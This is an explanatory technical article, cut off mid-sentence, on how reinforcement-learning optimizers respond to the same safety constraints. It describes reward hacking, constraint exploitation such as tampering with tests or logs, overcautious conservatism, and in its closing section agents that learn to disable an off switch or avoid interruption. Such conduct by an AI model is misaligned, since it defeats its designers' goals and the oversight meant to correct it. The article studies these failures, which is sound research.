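# Does the choice of optimizer change how safety constraints shape learned behavior?

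## What is being compared: optimizers, constraints and unwanted behavior

In reinforcement learning, a computer program follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. A training procedure changes the policy through trial and error so that it collects more reward, a number the designer assigns to what happens. Designers who want to prevent harm usually add a constraint, such as a penalty for collisions, a cap on motor force or a supervisor that can block an action. Several quite different training procedures can use the same reward and constraint. If they produce different behavior, a constraint that worked in tests under one procedure may not work under another.

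An old textbook exercise, cliff walking, shows that the behavior can differ. An agent has to cross a grid of squares with a cliff along one edge. Each step earns −1 and a step over the edge earns −100, in the version that *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) takes from Richard Sutton's textbook. Two procedures, Q-learning and Sarsa, can both train on this grid. Each keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in square $s$, and each explores by taking a random action some of the time. After a step that earned $r$ and led to square $s'$, they move the estimate toward slightly different targets:

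$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later reward. The Q-learning target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, while the Sarsa target uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random. This difference is enough to change the learned behavior. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), with 30 percent random exploration, the Q-learning agent learned to walk right above the cliff, while the Sarsa agent learned to keep its distance.

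Which agent is safer depends on when they are compared. During training, the Q-learning agent occasionally falls off. Once the random actions are switched off after training, its route is the best available, while Sarsa's detour loses a point for every extra step. The difference can also disappear, because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning if exploration fades out gradually enough. The detour therefore comes from the random actions used to explore, and from whether the learning procedure counts them against the policy. Both agents learn tables of values, so the example shows only that a similar effect is possible in the larger methods people now use.

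### Four ways to turn scores into a new policy

Here, an optimizer is the whole procedure that uses reward to change a policy. Machine learning researchers also use the word more narrowly, for the rule that converts a gradient into a parameter update, such as Adam or SGD. Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. This is a reason to keep track of the update rule when comparing whole procedures, but swapping Adam for SGD within one procedure is a separate experiment.

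Modern policies are mostly neural networks, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the thousands to billions of numbers that fix what it does.

A policy gradient works on actions. The network gives a probability for each possible action and the agent draws one at every step. By the end of the episode the sequence of actions $\mathbf{a}$ has earned a total reward $R(\mathbf{a})$. The procedure computes which change to $\theta$ would make those actions more likely, and moves $\theta$ that way in proportion to the reward. With $n$ episodes and a learning rate $\alpha$, the simplest version, REINFORCE, is

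$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\mathbf{a}_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\mathbf{a}_i;\theta).$$

Exploration noise is in the actions and is drawn afresh at every step. Selection also acts on the actions, making those taken in high-scoring episodes more probable.

For language models, where an action is a token (a word or piece of a word), the two common versions are PPO and GRPO. Both replace the raw reward with an advantage $\hat A$, an estimate of how much better an answer did than expected. PPO takes the expectation from a second trained network. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the rest of its group. Both also limit the size of an update. If $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, they maximize

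$$\min\big[\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,\hat A\big],$$

so moving a probability by more than a fraction $\delta$ in the favored direction brings no further gain. The clip is there for stable training. It still means that PPO and GRPO discourage large departures from the last policy when nobody has added a safety constraint at all.

An evolution strategy moves the noise from the actions to the parameters. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use this loop:

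1. Draw $n$ random vectors $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Build $n$ copies of the policy with parameters $\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, run each for an episode and record its total return $F_i$.
3. Add up the noise vectors, each weighted by its return, and move $\theta$ along the sum:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

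Each copy keeps the same noise for its whole episode. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models with only 30 copies per update. Each copy always outputs its most probable token, so every difference in score comes from the parameters. The copies are discarded after the update, but each contributes a direction, and once the scores are centered at zero, below-average copies push $\theta$ away from themselves. The update raises the average score across the copies, so it favors parameters that still work after a random nudge, as *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) points out. Near a penalty, this could create a safety margin. An evolution strategy uses only the episode's total reward, whereas policy gradient methods can use the timing of each reward. A penalty for one bad step therefore enters the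 evolution strategy's update only as a slightly lower total, with no record of which step caused it.

A genetic algorithm adds the same kind of noise but selects whole networks by score, and those it doesn't select contribute nothing to the next generation. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, built a deliberately simple one with a population of 1,000 networks. In each generation they scored every network, kept the top $T$ as parents, and filled the next generation by picking parents at random and mutating them, $\theta'=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$. They also carried over one unmutated copy of the best network. To avoid choosing a network that had just been lucky, they first ran the top ten for 30 more episodes each.

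Such and colleagues class evolution strategies with the gradient methods, because the weighted sum above approximates a gradient, and they set their own genetic algorithm apart. The distinction matters for claims about "evolution" because a single network that happens to find an exploit can produce many members of the next generation in a genetic algorithm, while in an evolution strategy it is one term among $n$. Salimans and colleagues reduce its influence further by replacing scores with ranks. Selection pressure is how strongly an optimizer favors its best-scoring candidates over the rest, and lowering $T$ in a genetic algorithm raises it.

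Population-based training puts selection on top of gradient learning. In the scheme of Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, several workers train in parallel, each with its own parameters $\theta$ and hyperparameters $h$, which are settings such as the learning rate. For reinforcement learning the cycle runs as follows:

1. Each worker takes ordinary gradient steps, $\theta\leftarrow\mathrm{step}(\theta\mid h)$.
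2. The system scores each worker, $p\leftarrow\mathrm{eval}(\theta)$, on its last ten episodes.
3. Every one to ten million agent steps, a worker in the bottom 20 percent copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a random worker in the top 20 percent.
4. The copying worker multiplies each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8 at random and resumes training.

(This is one of two copying rules they tried; the other uses a statistical test between pairs of workers.) Noise enters through the actions inside each worker and through the hyperparameters across workers, and selection acts on whole learners. The score in step 2 can differ from the function that the gradient follows. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two workers that should maximize $1.2-(\theta_0^2+\theta_1^2)$, where each worker's gradient initially omits one of the two squared terms. Trained separately, both stall at about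 0.4. When the weaker worker copies the stronger every four iterations and perturbs its settings, the pair reaches the optimum. Similarly, if the designer includes a penalty in the gradient's objective but not in the evaluation, selection among the workers does not account for it.

### The forms a constraint can take

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard formal statement. Alongside the reward $r$ there is a cost $c$, for example 1 for each collision, and a limit $d$:

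$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below $d$. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can exceed it in some episodes and still comply. With several limits, the best policy may have to randomize between actions, and an optimizer that trains deterministic policies cannot learn such a policy.

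Designers build the limit into training in several ways, some of which fit one optimizer better than another. The simplest is a fixed penalty, which replaces the reward with $r-\lambda c$ for some constant $\lambda$. Any optimizer can use it because the penalty is part of the score. However, the penalty only discourages cost and does not cap it. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for safe learning from camera images, notes that the method does not guarantee that cost will stay under the threshold.

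The Lagrangian method adjusts the price during training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Because each update to $\lambda$ depends on the current policy's cost, two optimizers that start with the same $\lambda$ can soon be training under different penalties, even if a study uses exactly the same update rule and limit for both.

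An override changes the action but not the reward. A safety filter, for example, checks each proposed action and replaces any that is not allowed. Kushwaha and colleagues mention a safety layer that projects a robot's commands back inside a torque limit, which suits cases where a single breach can ruin the hardware. With a policy gradient, the designer must then decide whether the update credits the action the policy proposed or the one the filter substituted. An evolution strategy doesn't require this choice because its update contains no action probabilities.

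Optimizers that rank candidates can also take the constraint as a rule of selection. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measure each candidate's violation as

$$\phi(\pi)=\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big)^2$$

and sort the population by comparing neighbors. If both candidates satisfy the limit, the one with more reward goes higher. Otherwise the one with the smaller violation does, except that with a preset probability reward decides anyway, which leaves some room for promising candidates that break the limit. Hu and colleagues designed this for a hybrid in which an evolving population supplies experience to a gradient learner. Adding a penalty to the gradient learner alone, they argue, leaves the population selecting on reward only, and the learner then trains largely on experience from policies that ignored the constraint.

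Language model training mostly relies on a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual objective as expected reward minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference. The penalty discourages all such movement, harmful or not. Policy gradient methods apply it in different ways. PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, while GRPO adds it to the loss, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. The DeepSeek-R1 training also periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. Qiu and colleagues cite work in which putting the penalty in the reward rather than the loss, or the reverse, changed performance markedly. The evolution strategy they use does not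 differentiate a loss, so a KL term would have to go into the score.

### Three kinds of unwanted behavior

Specification gaming, which most language model papers call reward hacking, is scoring well on the stated reward while defeating its purpose. Wang and colleagues distinguish the proxy reward $\tilde r$, which the optimizer maximizes, from the true reward $r^\star$, which the designer cares about, and define the gap $\Delta=r^\star-\tilde r$. Gaming occurs when training shifts the policy toward outputs that raise $\tilde r$ and lower $r^\star$.

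Qiu and colleagues give an unusually simple example of a reward that can be gamed. To train a model to answer briefly, they set the reward to $-|\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)|$, the negative of the difference in length between the answer $y$ and a short correct answer $s$. One of the two training prompts asks for 3 + 5, and the correct answer is "8", so any single character gets the maximum reward. To measure gaming, researchers can score the outputs with a check not used in training, such as whether the answer is right, and see whether that score falls while the proxy rises. A cruder measure is the share of outputs that a reader marks as hacks. Both methods require access to the true reward on at least a sample of outputs, but people usually train on a proxy because the true reward is hard to obtain.

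Constraint exploitation means satisfying or avoiding the letter of a constraint while defeating its purpose. For instance, Hu and colleagues cap a simulated robot's average torque over an episode at 0.4. A policy could comply by combining long gentle stretches with short violent ones, which would defeat the cap's purpose if it exists to protect the motors. This reading of their constraint is hypothetical, and they report no such behavior. The nearest categories in Wang and colleagues' taxonomy are exploits aimed at the evaluator, such as concealing errors from a judge, and exploits aimed at the environment, such as rewriting tests or tampering with logs. Measuring exploitation requires a second cost that tracks the actual harm and that the optimizer never uses. Exploitation occurs when the recorded cost is below $d$ but the harm that the limit was supposed to prevent still happens. For an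 override, one can count the episodes in which the agent disables or sidesteps it.

Conservatism is giving up permitted reward by staying further from a constraint than it requires. Measuring it requires both the unused allowance, $d-J_c(\pi)$, and the reward shortfall against the best known policy that respects the same limit. An unused allowance is harmless if it does not reduce reward. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) reports the share of environments in which a method keeps its cost under 25 and the number in which it earns the highest reward while doing so. A robot that never moved could do very well on the first measure wherever cost comes from moving into hazards.

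Authors often use "conservative" more loosely. *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2023) calls a policy trained with a Lagrangian constraint "more conservative" than plain PPO, and describes it stopping abruptly instead of hitting an obstacle. Stopping in that case may simply be compliance with the constraint. Similarly, Sarsa's detour on the cliff counts as conservatism only if the agent stops taking random actions after training.

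### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning often run the opposite experiment from the one needed here. The baselines in *CRAX* mostly build on PPO, which keeps the optimizer roughly constant while the constraint method varies. To isolate the optimizer, a study has to vary that and hold these things fixed:

- The starting policy, including the network and the available actions. Salimans and colleagues gave their evolution strategy and a policy gradient method identical networks on simulated robots, but for hopping and swimming they cut the actions into ten bins for the evolution strategy only.
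- The reward. Policy gradient methods often discount later rewards to reduce noise in their estimates, and evolution strategies have no need to, so one reward function can become two objectives.
- The constraint, in its form, its strength and the place where it enters. In their test of brief answers, Qiu and colleagues compared GRPO at various KL penalties with an evolution strategy that had none.
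- The amount of search. Salimans and colleagues gave their evolution strategy 1 billion game frames against 320 million for the policy gradient baseline, which made the computation roughly equal and the experience very unequal. *TRINITY* (2025), which trains a coordinator for language models, equalized the number of evaluations across an evolution strategy, REINFORCE and random search. It also set the range for random search from weights that the evolution strategy had already found, which gave random search a head start. *FSPO* (2026), a study of language model training under a budget, gives every method the same maximum of training tokens and reports step counts, so that a hidden change in budget cannot explain a gain.
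- The reward reached. An optimizer that has made little progress has had little opportunity to game anything, so rates of gaming are comparable only at similar proxy reward.
- The tuning effort. For brief answers, Qiu and colleagues tried eleven penalty strengths for GRPO and three noise levels for the evolution strategy. Extra settings improve the best run and also create more chances for a bad one, so it is hard to say which side this favored.

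The cliff example adds another condition to the list, that exploration noise at test time should be off for both policies or on for both. A study will rarely meet every condition. Such and colleagues warn that algorithms trade off computation, running time and data differently, so matching algorithms on one of these usually leaves them unequal on another. In particular, optimizers given equal amounts of search tend to reach different rewards. The practical remedy is to save policies throughout training and compare them twice, once at equal search and once at equal reward.

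## What theory predicts when optimizers face the same constraint

We can use small calculations to partly predict how an optimizer will respond to a constraint from the way it turns scores into an update. The three examples here use invented numbers to illustrate the direction of an effect, but its size in a real network could be very different.

### Noise and the distance from a limit

Suppose a policy has one parameter $x$ between 0 and 1.5. The reward is $x$ up to a limit at 1, and $x-P$ beyond it, where $P$ is a penalty. A hill climber that keeps only those small steps that raise the reward will climb to 1 and stop. An evolution strategy climbs the average reward of its noisy copies, which here sit at $x+s\varepsilon$, with Gaussian noise of width $s$. Ignoring the few copies that land outside the range, that average is

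$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+s\varepsilon)\big]=x-P\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{x-1}{s}\Big).$$

Here $f$ is the reward and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, so the last term is the penalty times the share of copies past the limit. The climb ends where one more step gains as much reward as it costs in extra penalties:

$$\frac{P}{s}\,\varphi\!\Big(\frac{1-x}{s}\Big)=1,$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. For $P=10$ and $s=0.1$ this gives $x\approx0.73$, and about 0.3 percent of the copies still cross the limit. For $s=0.01$ it gives $x\approx0.97$. Solving for the margin shows what controls it:

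$$1-x=s\sqrt{2\ln\frac{P}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}}.$$

The margin is nearly proportional to the noise and depends only weakly on the penalty. Raising $P$ from 10 to 1,000 widens the margin from 0.27 to 0.41. If the designer switches the noise off after training, the policy at 0.73 is conservative because it gives up 0.27 of permitted reward. But 0.73 is optimal if similar disturbances continue when the policy is used.

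Averaging also lets an optimizer that follows slopes respond to a sudden penalty. Cho and Han (2026) point out in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the averaged objective is smooth even when the reward is simply right or wrong. *Direct From Darwin* (2026), which derives optimizers from evolutionary theory, adds that the slope of the average equals the average of the slopes. That equality fails at a jump in the reward. In the example, the reward has slope 1 on both sides of the limit, so a method that averaged only slopes would go straight past the limit to 1.5. Evolution strategies and policy gradients avoid this because they use scores instead of differentiating the reward.

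A policy gradient can produce the same margin. If the policy draws a single action from a Gaussian with mean $x$ and fixed width $s$, its expected reward is again $J(x)$, so its mean also settles at 0.73. The margin depends on the noise remaining. Many policy gradient methods learn the width along with the mean, and below the limit $J$ always rises as $s$ shrinks, so the width tends toward zero and the margin closes. The evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues keeps its width fixed, but other evolution strategies adjust theirs and could lose the margin too.

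The result also depends on where the noise enters. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the reward is the average action, and a penalty of 10 applies once if any step crosses the limit. The evolution strategy, which draws noise once per episode, still settles at 0.73. The policy gradient draws noise at every step, so it has 100 chances to cross the limit and settles lower, at about 0.59. If the penalty instead applies to each step that crosses the limit and is averaged like the reward, the two methods settle at the same value again.

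A limit on average cost has a similar effect. If at most 5 percent of runs may cross, either kind of noisy learner with $s=0.1$ stops near 0.84. Once the noise is turned off, no run crosses, so the allowance goes unused. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) analyze this step from noisy training to noise-free use in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm can put the noise in the actions or in the parameters, under the same cost limits. They prove that both versions converge to the best deterministic policy under several assumptions, including gradient domination, which roughly means that the policy is nearly optimal wherever the slope is nearly zero. The penalty example breaks that assumption because its slope is also zero at about 1.27, where the average reward is very low. Either learner climbs to 1.5 and stays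 there if it starts beyond that point.

A genetic algorithm with the same parameter noise doesn't have to keep a margin. When it mutates a parent at 0.99 with $s=0.1$, about 46 percent of the offspring cross the limit and score badly, but their failures don't lower the parent's score. If the algorithm carries its best network over unchanged, as Such and colleagues' does, its final answer can be right at the limit.

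Joel Lehman and colleagues tested the averaging argument on two-dimensional reward landscapes in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They compared an evolution strategy with a finite-difference climber, which estimates the slope at a single point from tiny nudges. On one landscape, the reward rises along a path that keeps narrowing. The evolution strategy stalled early with noise of width 0.12 and got further with less noise, while the climber reached the end of the path. This matches the conservatism in the example.

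Another of their landscapes shows why the average reward across copies is not a reliable measure of safety. The reward is highest in a ring around a small hole, where it is zero. With a noise width of 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole because most of its copies landed on the ring. With a width of 0.04 it stayed clear of the hole, and with 0.002 it sat on the hole's edge, much like the climber. If the hole were a forbidden region, the run with the widest noise would produce a policy that violates the constraint even though most of its copies complied. This happens easily when the forbidden region is thin. In one dimension, with a noise width of 0.16, only 5 percent of copies fall within a strip 0.02 wide centered on the current parameters.

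A learner that samples with wide noise can also cross a penalty. Lehman and colleagues put a strip of zero reward between the start and a better region. The evolution strategy crossed it with a noise width of 0.18, while the climber got stuck. The climber could also cross with enough momentum, but it then also entered the zero-reward area when nothing better lay beyond. The evolution strategy stayed where it was in that case. So a penalty that blocks an exploit may stop a learner that takes small steps but not one that samples widely.

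All these results depend on the noise being wide, and it's hard to say whether it is wide in a large network. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, prove that the gradients of evolution strategies and finite differences converge as the number of parameters grows. Both match the ordinary gradient at the center only if the noise is small. In a network of $d$ parameters, a typical perturbation has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, which can be large even if $\sigma$ is tiny. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that the evolution strategy's gradient approaches the ordinary gradient when $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.000012, and Qiu and colleagues used $\sigma=0.001$, about 80 times more. This comparison is rough, because the theorem concerns a limit and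 sets no cutoff for a given model. Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that averaging over copies makes a reward harder to hack could therefore still be right.

For a safety margin, what counts is how much the noise changes behavior. If a constrained quantity $g(\theta)$, such as motor torque, responds roughly linearly to the parameters, noise of width $\sigma$ in each of them spreads $g$ by

$$s=\sigma\,\lVert\nabla g(\theta)\rVert.$$

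An evolution strategy can therefore avoid the penalty by backing away from the limit, or by moving to parameters where $g$ barely responds to noise. Only the first is possible in the one-parameter example, but a large network may also allow the second, in which case the policy becomes robust to the noise and stays close to the limit.

Lehman and colleagues found this kind of robustness in a simulated humanoid. They used an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy gradient method, to train ten networks each, until every network walked well enough to score about 6,000. They then added noise of width 0.02 to each network's parameters and compared the median score with the original. The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their score than the others. The methods were matched on network, reward and score, but the evolution strategy had trained with the same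 noise used in the test, the genetic algorithm with about a ninth as much, and TRPO with none in its parameters. The task also had no safety limit, so the result shows that averaging shapes large networks, but not whether it keeps them further from a constraint.

An evolution strategy also randomly moves parameters that don't affect the reward, because its noise touches every parameter. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) predicts that on a flat reward the squared distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of updates. In language models trained on a reasoning task, total drift followed this pattern under an evolution strategy but not under GRPO. With the settings of Qiu and colleagues (30 copies and a learning rate of 0.0005), an update with no signal would move each parameter by roughly 0.0001. Such drift could wear away safe behavior that the reward doesn't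 measure. But the random-walk argument gives no reason to expect the drift to favor violations, and the drift is small along any single direction.

### How the size of a penalty reaches the update

The margin example used raw scores, and many optimizers rescale scores before using them. Suppose five candidates earn 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the two best break the limit. A penalty of 5 and a penalty of 500 produce the same ranking, with the three safe candidates on top in order of reward. Z-scores, which subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, come out very differently:

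| Reward before the penalty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (violates) | 5 (violates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score with a penalty of 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Z-score with a penalty of 500 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | −1.23 | −1.22 |

With the larger penalty, the update still pushes away from candidates that violate the constraint, but it treats the best and worst safe candidates almost the same. The gap between neighboring safe candidates falls from 0.71 to 0.004. The gap returns once no candidate in the group violates the constraint, so an oversized penalty slows learning only while violations continue.

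GRPO and the evolution strategy of Qiu and colleagues both use z-scores, while the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues uses ranks. With z-scores, a huge penalty for one violation shrinks the differences among the other scores to almost nothing. GRPO normalizes within the answers to each question, so a violation affects the signal for that question only. Qiu and colleagues normalize across all 30 copies of the model, so a single violation affects the whole update. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of violating, this happens in about a quarter of updates.

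Z-scores can also make a tiny penalty very strong. Suppose all five candidates earn 3 and one of them violates. The violator gets −2 and the others get 0.5, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 500. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show how this interferes with a Lagrangian constraint. If the designer combines reward and cost first and normalizes afterward, the cost's effective weight is

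$$\tilde\lambda=\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the spread of the cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ the spread of the combined score. The multiplier $\lambda$ no longer controls the trade-off by itself. Their alternative is to normalize reward and cost separately and then combine them.

They compared combining rewards before normalizing them with normalizing first, using a gridworld with lava and a battery that runs down. The allowed violation rate was 1 percent for each hazard. When they combined first, both rates fell to nearly zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalized first, the rates rose toward 1 percent. On a driving benchmark, combining first instead led to too many violations. The model stayed within the drivable area in 88.7 percent of ordinary scenes, against a target of 99 percent, although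 the multiplier for that rule was close to its maximum. Normalizing first raised the figure to 92.8 percent. Both versions are GRPO with the same constraints, so combining first can make the same optimizer look too cautious in one task and too lax in another.

Researchers in evolutionary computation studied penalty size long before GRPO. *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) observes that when an algorithm selects by rank, a penalty matters only if it changes the ranking. In the five-candidate example, a penalty below 1 changes nothing. A penalty above 4 ranks every violator below every safe candidate, and increasing it further has no effect.

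Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, drops the penalty weight altogether and compares candidates in pairs using three rules:

1. A candidate that satisfies the constraints beats one that doesn't.
2. Between two that satisfy them, the better objective wins.
3. Between two that violate them, the smaller violation wins.

Deb motivated the rules with the design of a welded beam. With a small penalty, 13 of 50 runs never found a design that met the constraints. With large penalties, every run found one, but most ended with a cost more than 50 percent above the best known. The first design that met the constraints had such an advantage that its copies took over the population, so strong selection on a constraint caused early convergence. With the three rules and a step to preserve variety, 28 of 50 runs came within 1 percent of the best design. However,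 Deb had also switched from binary strings to real numbers. With the rules and the original binary coding, no run came within 50 percent, so the rules alone don't explain the improvement.

Stochastic ranking, the method of Runarsson and Yao, softens the first rule. It sorts candidates by comparing neighbors, and when a comparison involves a violator, the objective decides it with probability $P_f$. Hu and colleagues later used the same sort for policies. Runarsson and Yao call their optimizer an evolution strategy, but it keeps the best 30 of 200 candidates and discards the rest, so its selection is closer to a genetic algorithm's. They ran it 30 times on each of 13 test functions. Setting $P_f=0$, which always puts violators last, gave worse results than $P_f=0.45$ on six of them. A strict rule removes violating candidates, which can help the search move between separate safe regions. At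 $P_f=0.475$ most results improved again, but on one function only six of 30 runs found any solution that met the constraints.

Deb argued that such rules suit only methods that compare members of a population. A policy gradient that scores runs in groups can do something similar, as Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, show with a variant of GRPO. They subtract a term $K\bar\xi$ after normalizing, where $\bar\xi$ is the size of a run's violation, and prove that compliant runs get the higher average advantage if

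$$K>\frac{2\max|\hat A|}{\min\bar\xi},$$

with the minimum taken over the violators. In the five-candidate example, with each violation counted as 1, $K$ must exceed 2.83. With $K=3$ the violators drop to −2.29 and −1.59, and the safe candidates keep their gaps of 0.71. None of the safe ones has a positive advantage, though, so the update wouldn't reinforce any of them. Rownak and colleagues add a constant bonus for compliance, which corrects this.

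In one test, a hybrid vehicle had to end a 3,605-step trip with its battery near a target charge. The method met the target on a sustained basis in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 27.4 percent for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. The two methods also estimated advantages differently, but ablations confirmed that the ranking contributed to the improvement. A designer can therefore add a selection rule to either family.

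Normalization can harm training with an evolution strategy even without a constraint. Cho and Han trained language models with only two pairs of opposite perturbations and found that z-scoring made training collapse or degrade, while raw scores worked. With two pairs, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 unless the pairs tie. If one direction improves the reward by 3 and the other by 1, the update moves away from the second even though it helps. Researchers who study constraints with very few perturbed copies could easily mistake this effect of normalization for a weakness of evolution strategies.

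### Selecting on a handful of episodes

An optimizer can react only to violations that occur in its episodes, whatever the scaling. Suppose 100 candidates each break the limit in 5 percent of episodes, and each is tested for ten episodes. The chance that a candidate shows no violations is $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$, so about 60 pass.

Selection makes this worse when breaking the limit can earn extra reward. Suppose 50 of the candidates never violate the limit, and the other 50 use a shortcut that earns an extra 0.3 per episode but violates it in 5 percent of episodes, at a penalty of 10. The shortcut lowers the average reward per episode, since $0.3-0.05\times10=-0.2$. But in the ten-episode test, about 30 of the risky candidates never violate the limit, and they score 0.3 per episode higher than every safe candidate. An algorithm that keeps the top five will produce the next generation only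 from these risky candidates, and that generation faces the same test.

Real tests can be shorter still. The genetic algorithm that Lehman and colleagues ran on the humanoid had a population of 12,501, scored each network on five episodes and kept the top 5 percent. If every network had had a 50 percent chance of breaking some limit in each episode, about 390 would still have completed all five without a violation. Retesting helps, but it can take many episodes. A candidate that breaks the limit in 5 percent of episodes has a 95 percent chance of being caught within 59 episodes. With 100 such candidates, it takes 90 episodes before the expected number with no violations falls below one.

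An update that adds up raw scores handles the shortcut better. In REINFORCE and in an evolution strategy without normalization, each penalty counts in proportion to its size, so many updates average out to the true value of −0.2 and move the policy away from the shortcut. An evolution strategy that uses ranks moves toward the shortcut, because a risky candidate outranks a safe one in 60 percent of ten-episode tests and its rank doesn't reflect how badly it did in the other 40 percent.

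GRPO's z-scores have the same flaw. When four of a group's eight answers use the shortcut and each answer is scored once, 81 percent of groups contain no violation. In those groups, the shortcut answers get +1 and the safe ones −1. When one violation occurs, it also inflates the standard deviation, so the shortcut answers average only −0.34. Over many groups the update favors the shortcut, even though the penalty is large enough to give it a lower expected reward than the safe answer. Other variation in the rewards would weaken the effect. Dividing by a fixed number instead of each group's standard deviation would remove it.

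Rare high scores raise a similar problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* imagines 1,000 sampled copies, of which one has found a hack worth 100 while the rest earn 1, and expects an evolution strategy to move toward the hack. This is right if the scores are converted to z-scores, because the hacking copy gets a weight of about 32 and the others almost none, so nearly the whole update points toward that copy. If the scores are converted to ranks instead, and the other copies' scores differ slightly, the hacking copy's direction contributes only about 5 percent of the update's length. Even a large step toward the hack helps only if other copies near the new position can find it too.

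### Which differences belong to the optimizer

Most of the predictions above concern settings that a designer can change within one family of optimizers. Noise can be wide or narrow, fixed or learned. The update can use raw scores, ranks or z-scores, and both families can prioritize candidates that satisfy a constraint. A study that compares PPO with an evolution strategy at their usual settings changes several of these at once, so it could find a large difference in conservatism that would disappear if the evolution strategy reduced its noise during training.

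Leaving aside overrides, where the question is which action the update credits, a few predictions follow from the kind of optimizer. At equal parameter noise, a genetic algorithm that preserves its best network should end closer to a limit than an evolution strategy, and it should more often keep candidates that scored well by luck. An evolution strategy should drift more than a policy gradient in parameters that don't affect the reward. When the penalty is the same for one violation as for many, fresh noise at every step should make a policy gradient more cautious than an evolution strategy whose noise has the same effect on each action. Testing that last prediction would require matching the noise in behavior, keeping it fixed and using raw scores in both methods. If the policy gradient were still more cautious, the optimizer would be the likely cause.

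## Small test worlds where a supervisor overrides the agent

Overrides make it easier to put the same constraint on several learners, because they don't add a penalty to the reward that one optimizer would rank and another would rescale. Researchers have mostly compared learners under overrides in worlds small enough to work out the best policy by hand. They look for changes in the learned behavior that happen only because the override exists, such as a robot exploiting the constraint by learning to disable its off switch, or being conservative by giving up useful work because someone might interrupt it.

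### Interruptions under Q-learning and Sarsa

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside if it is out in the rain. These interruptions reduce the robot's reward for working outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside, even though the designer wanted the outdoor work done first.

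They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. Let $\pi$ be the policy the robot has learned and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ the one that the supervisor imposes. If $I(s)$ is the chance that the supervisor calls for an interruption in state $s$, and $\theta$ the chance that the call takes effect, the robot acts according to

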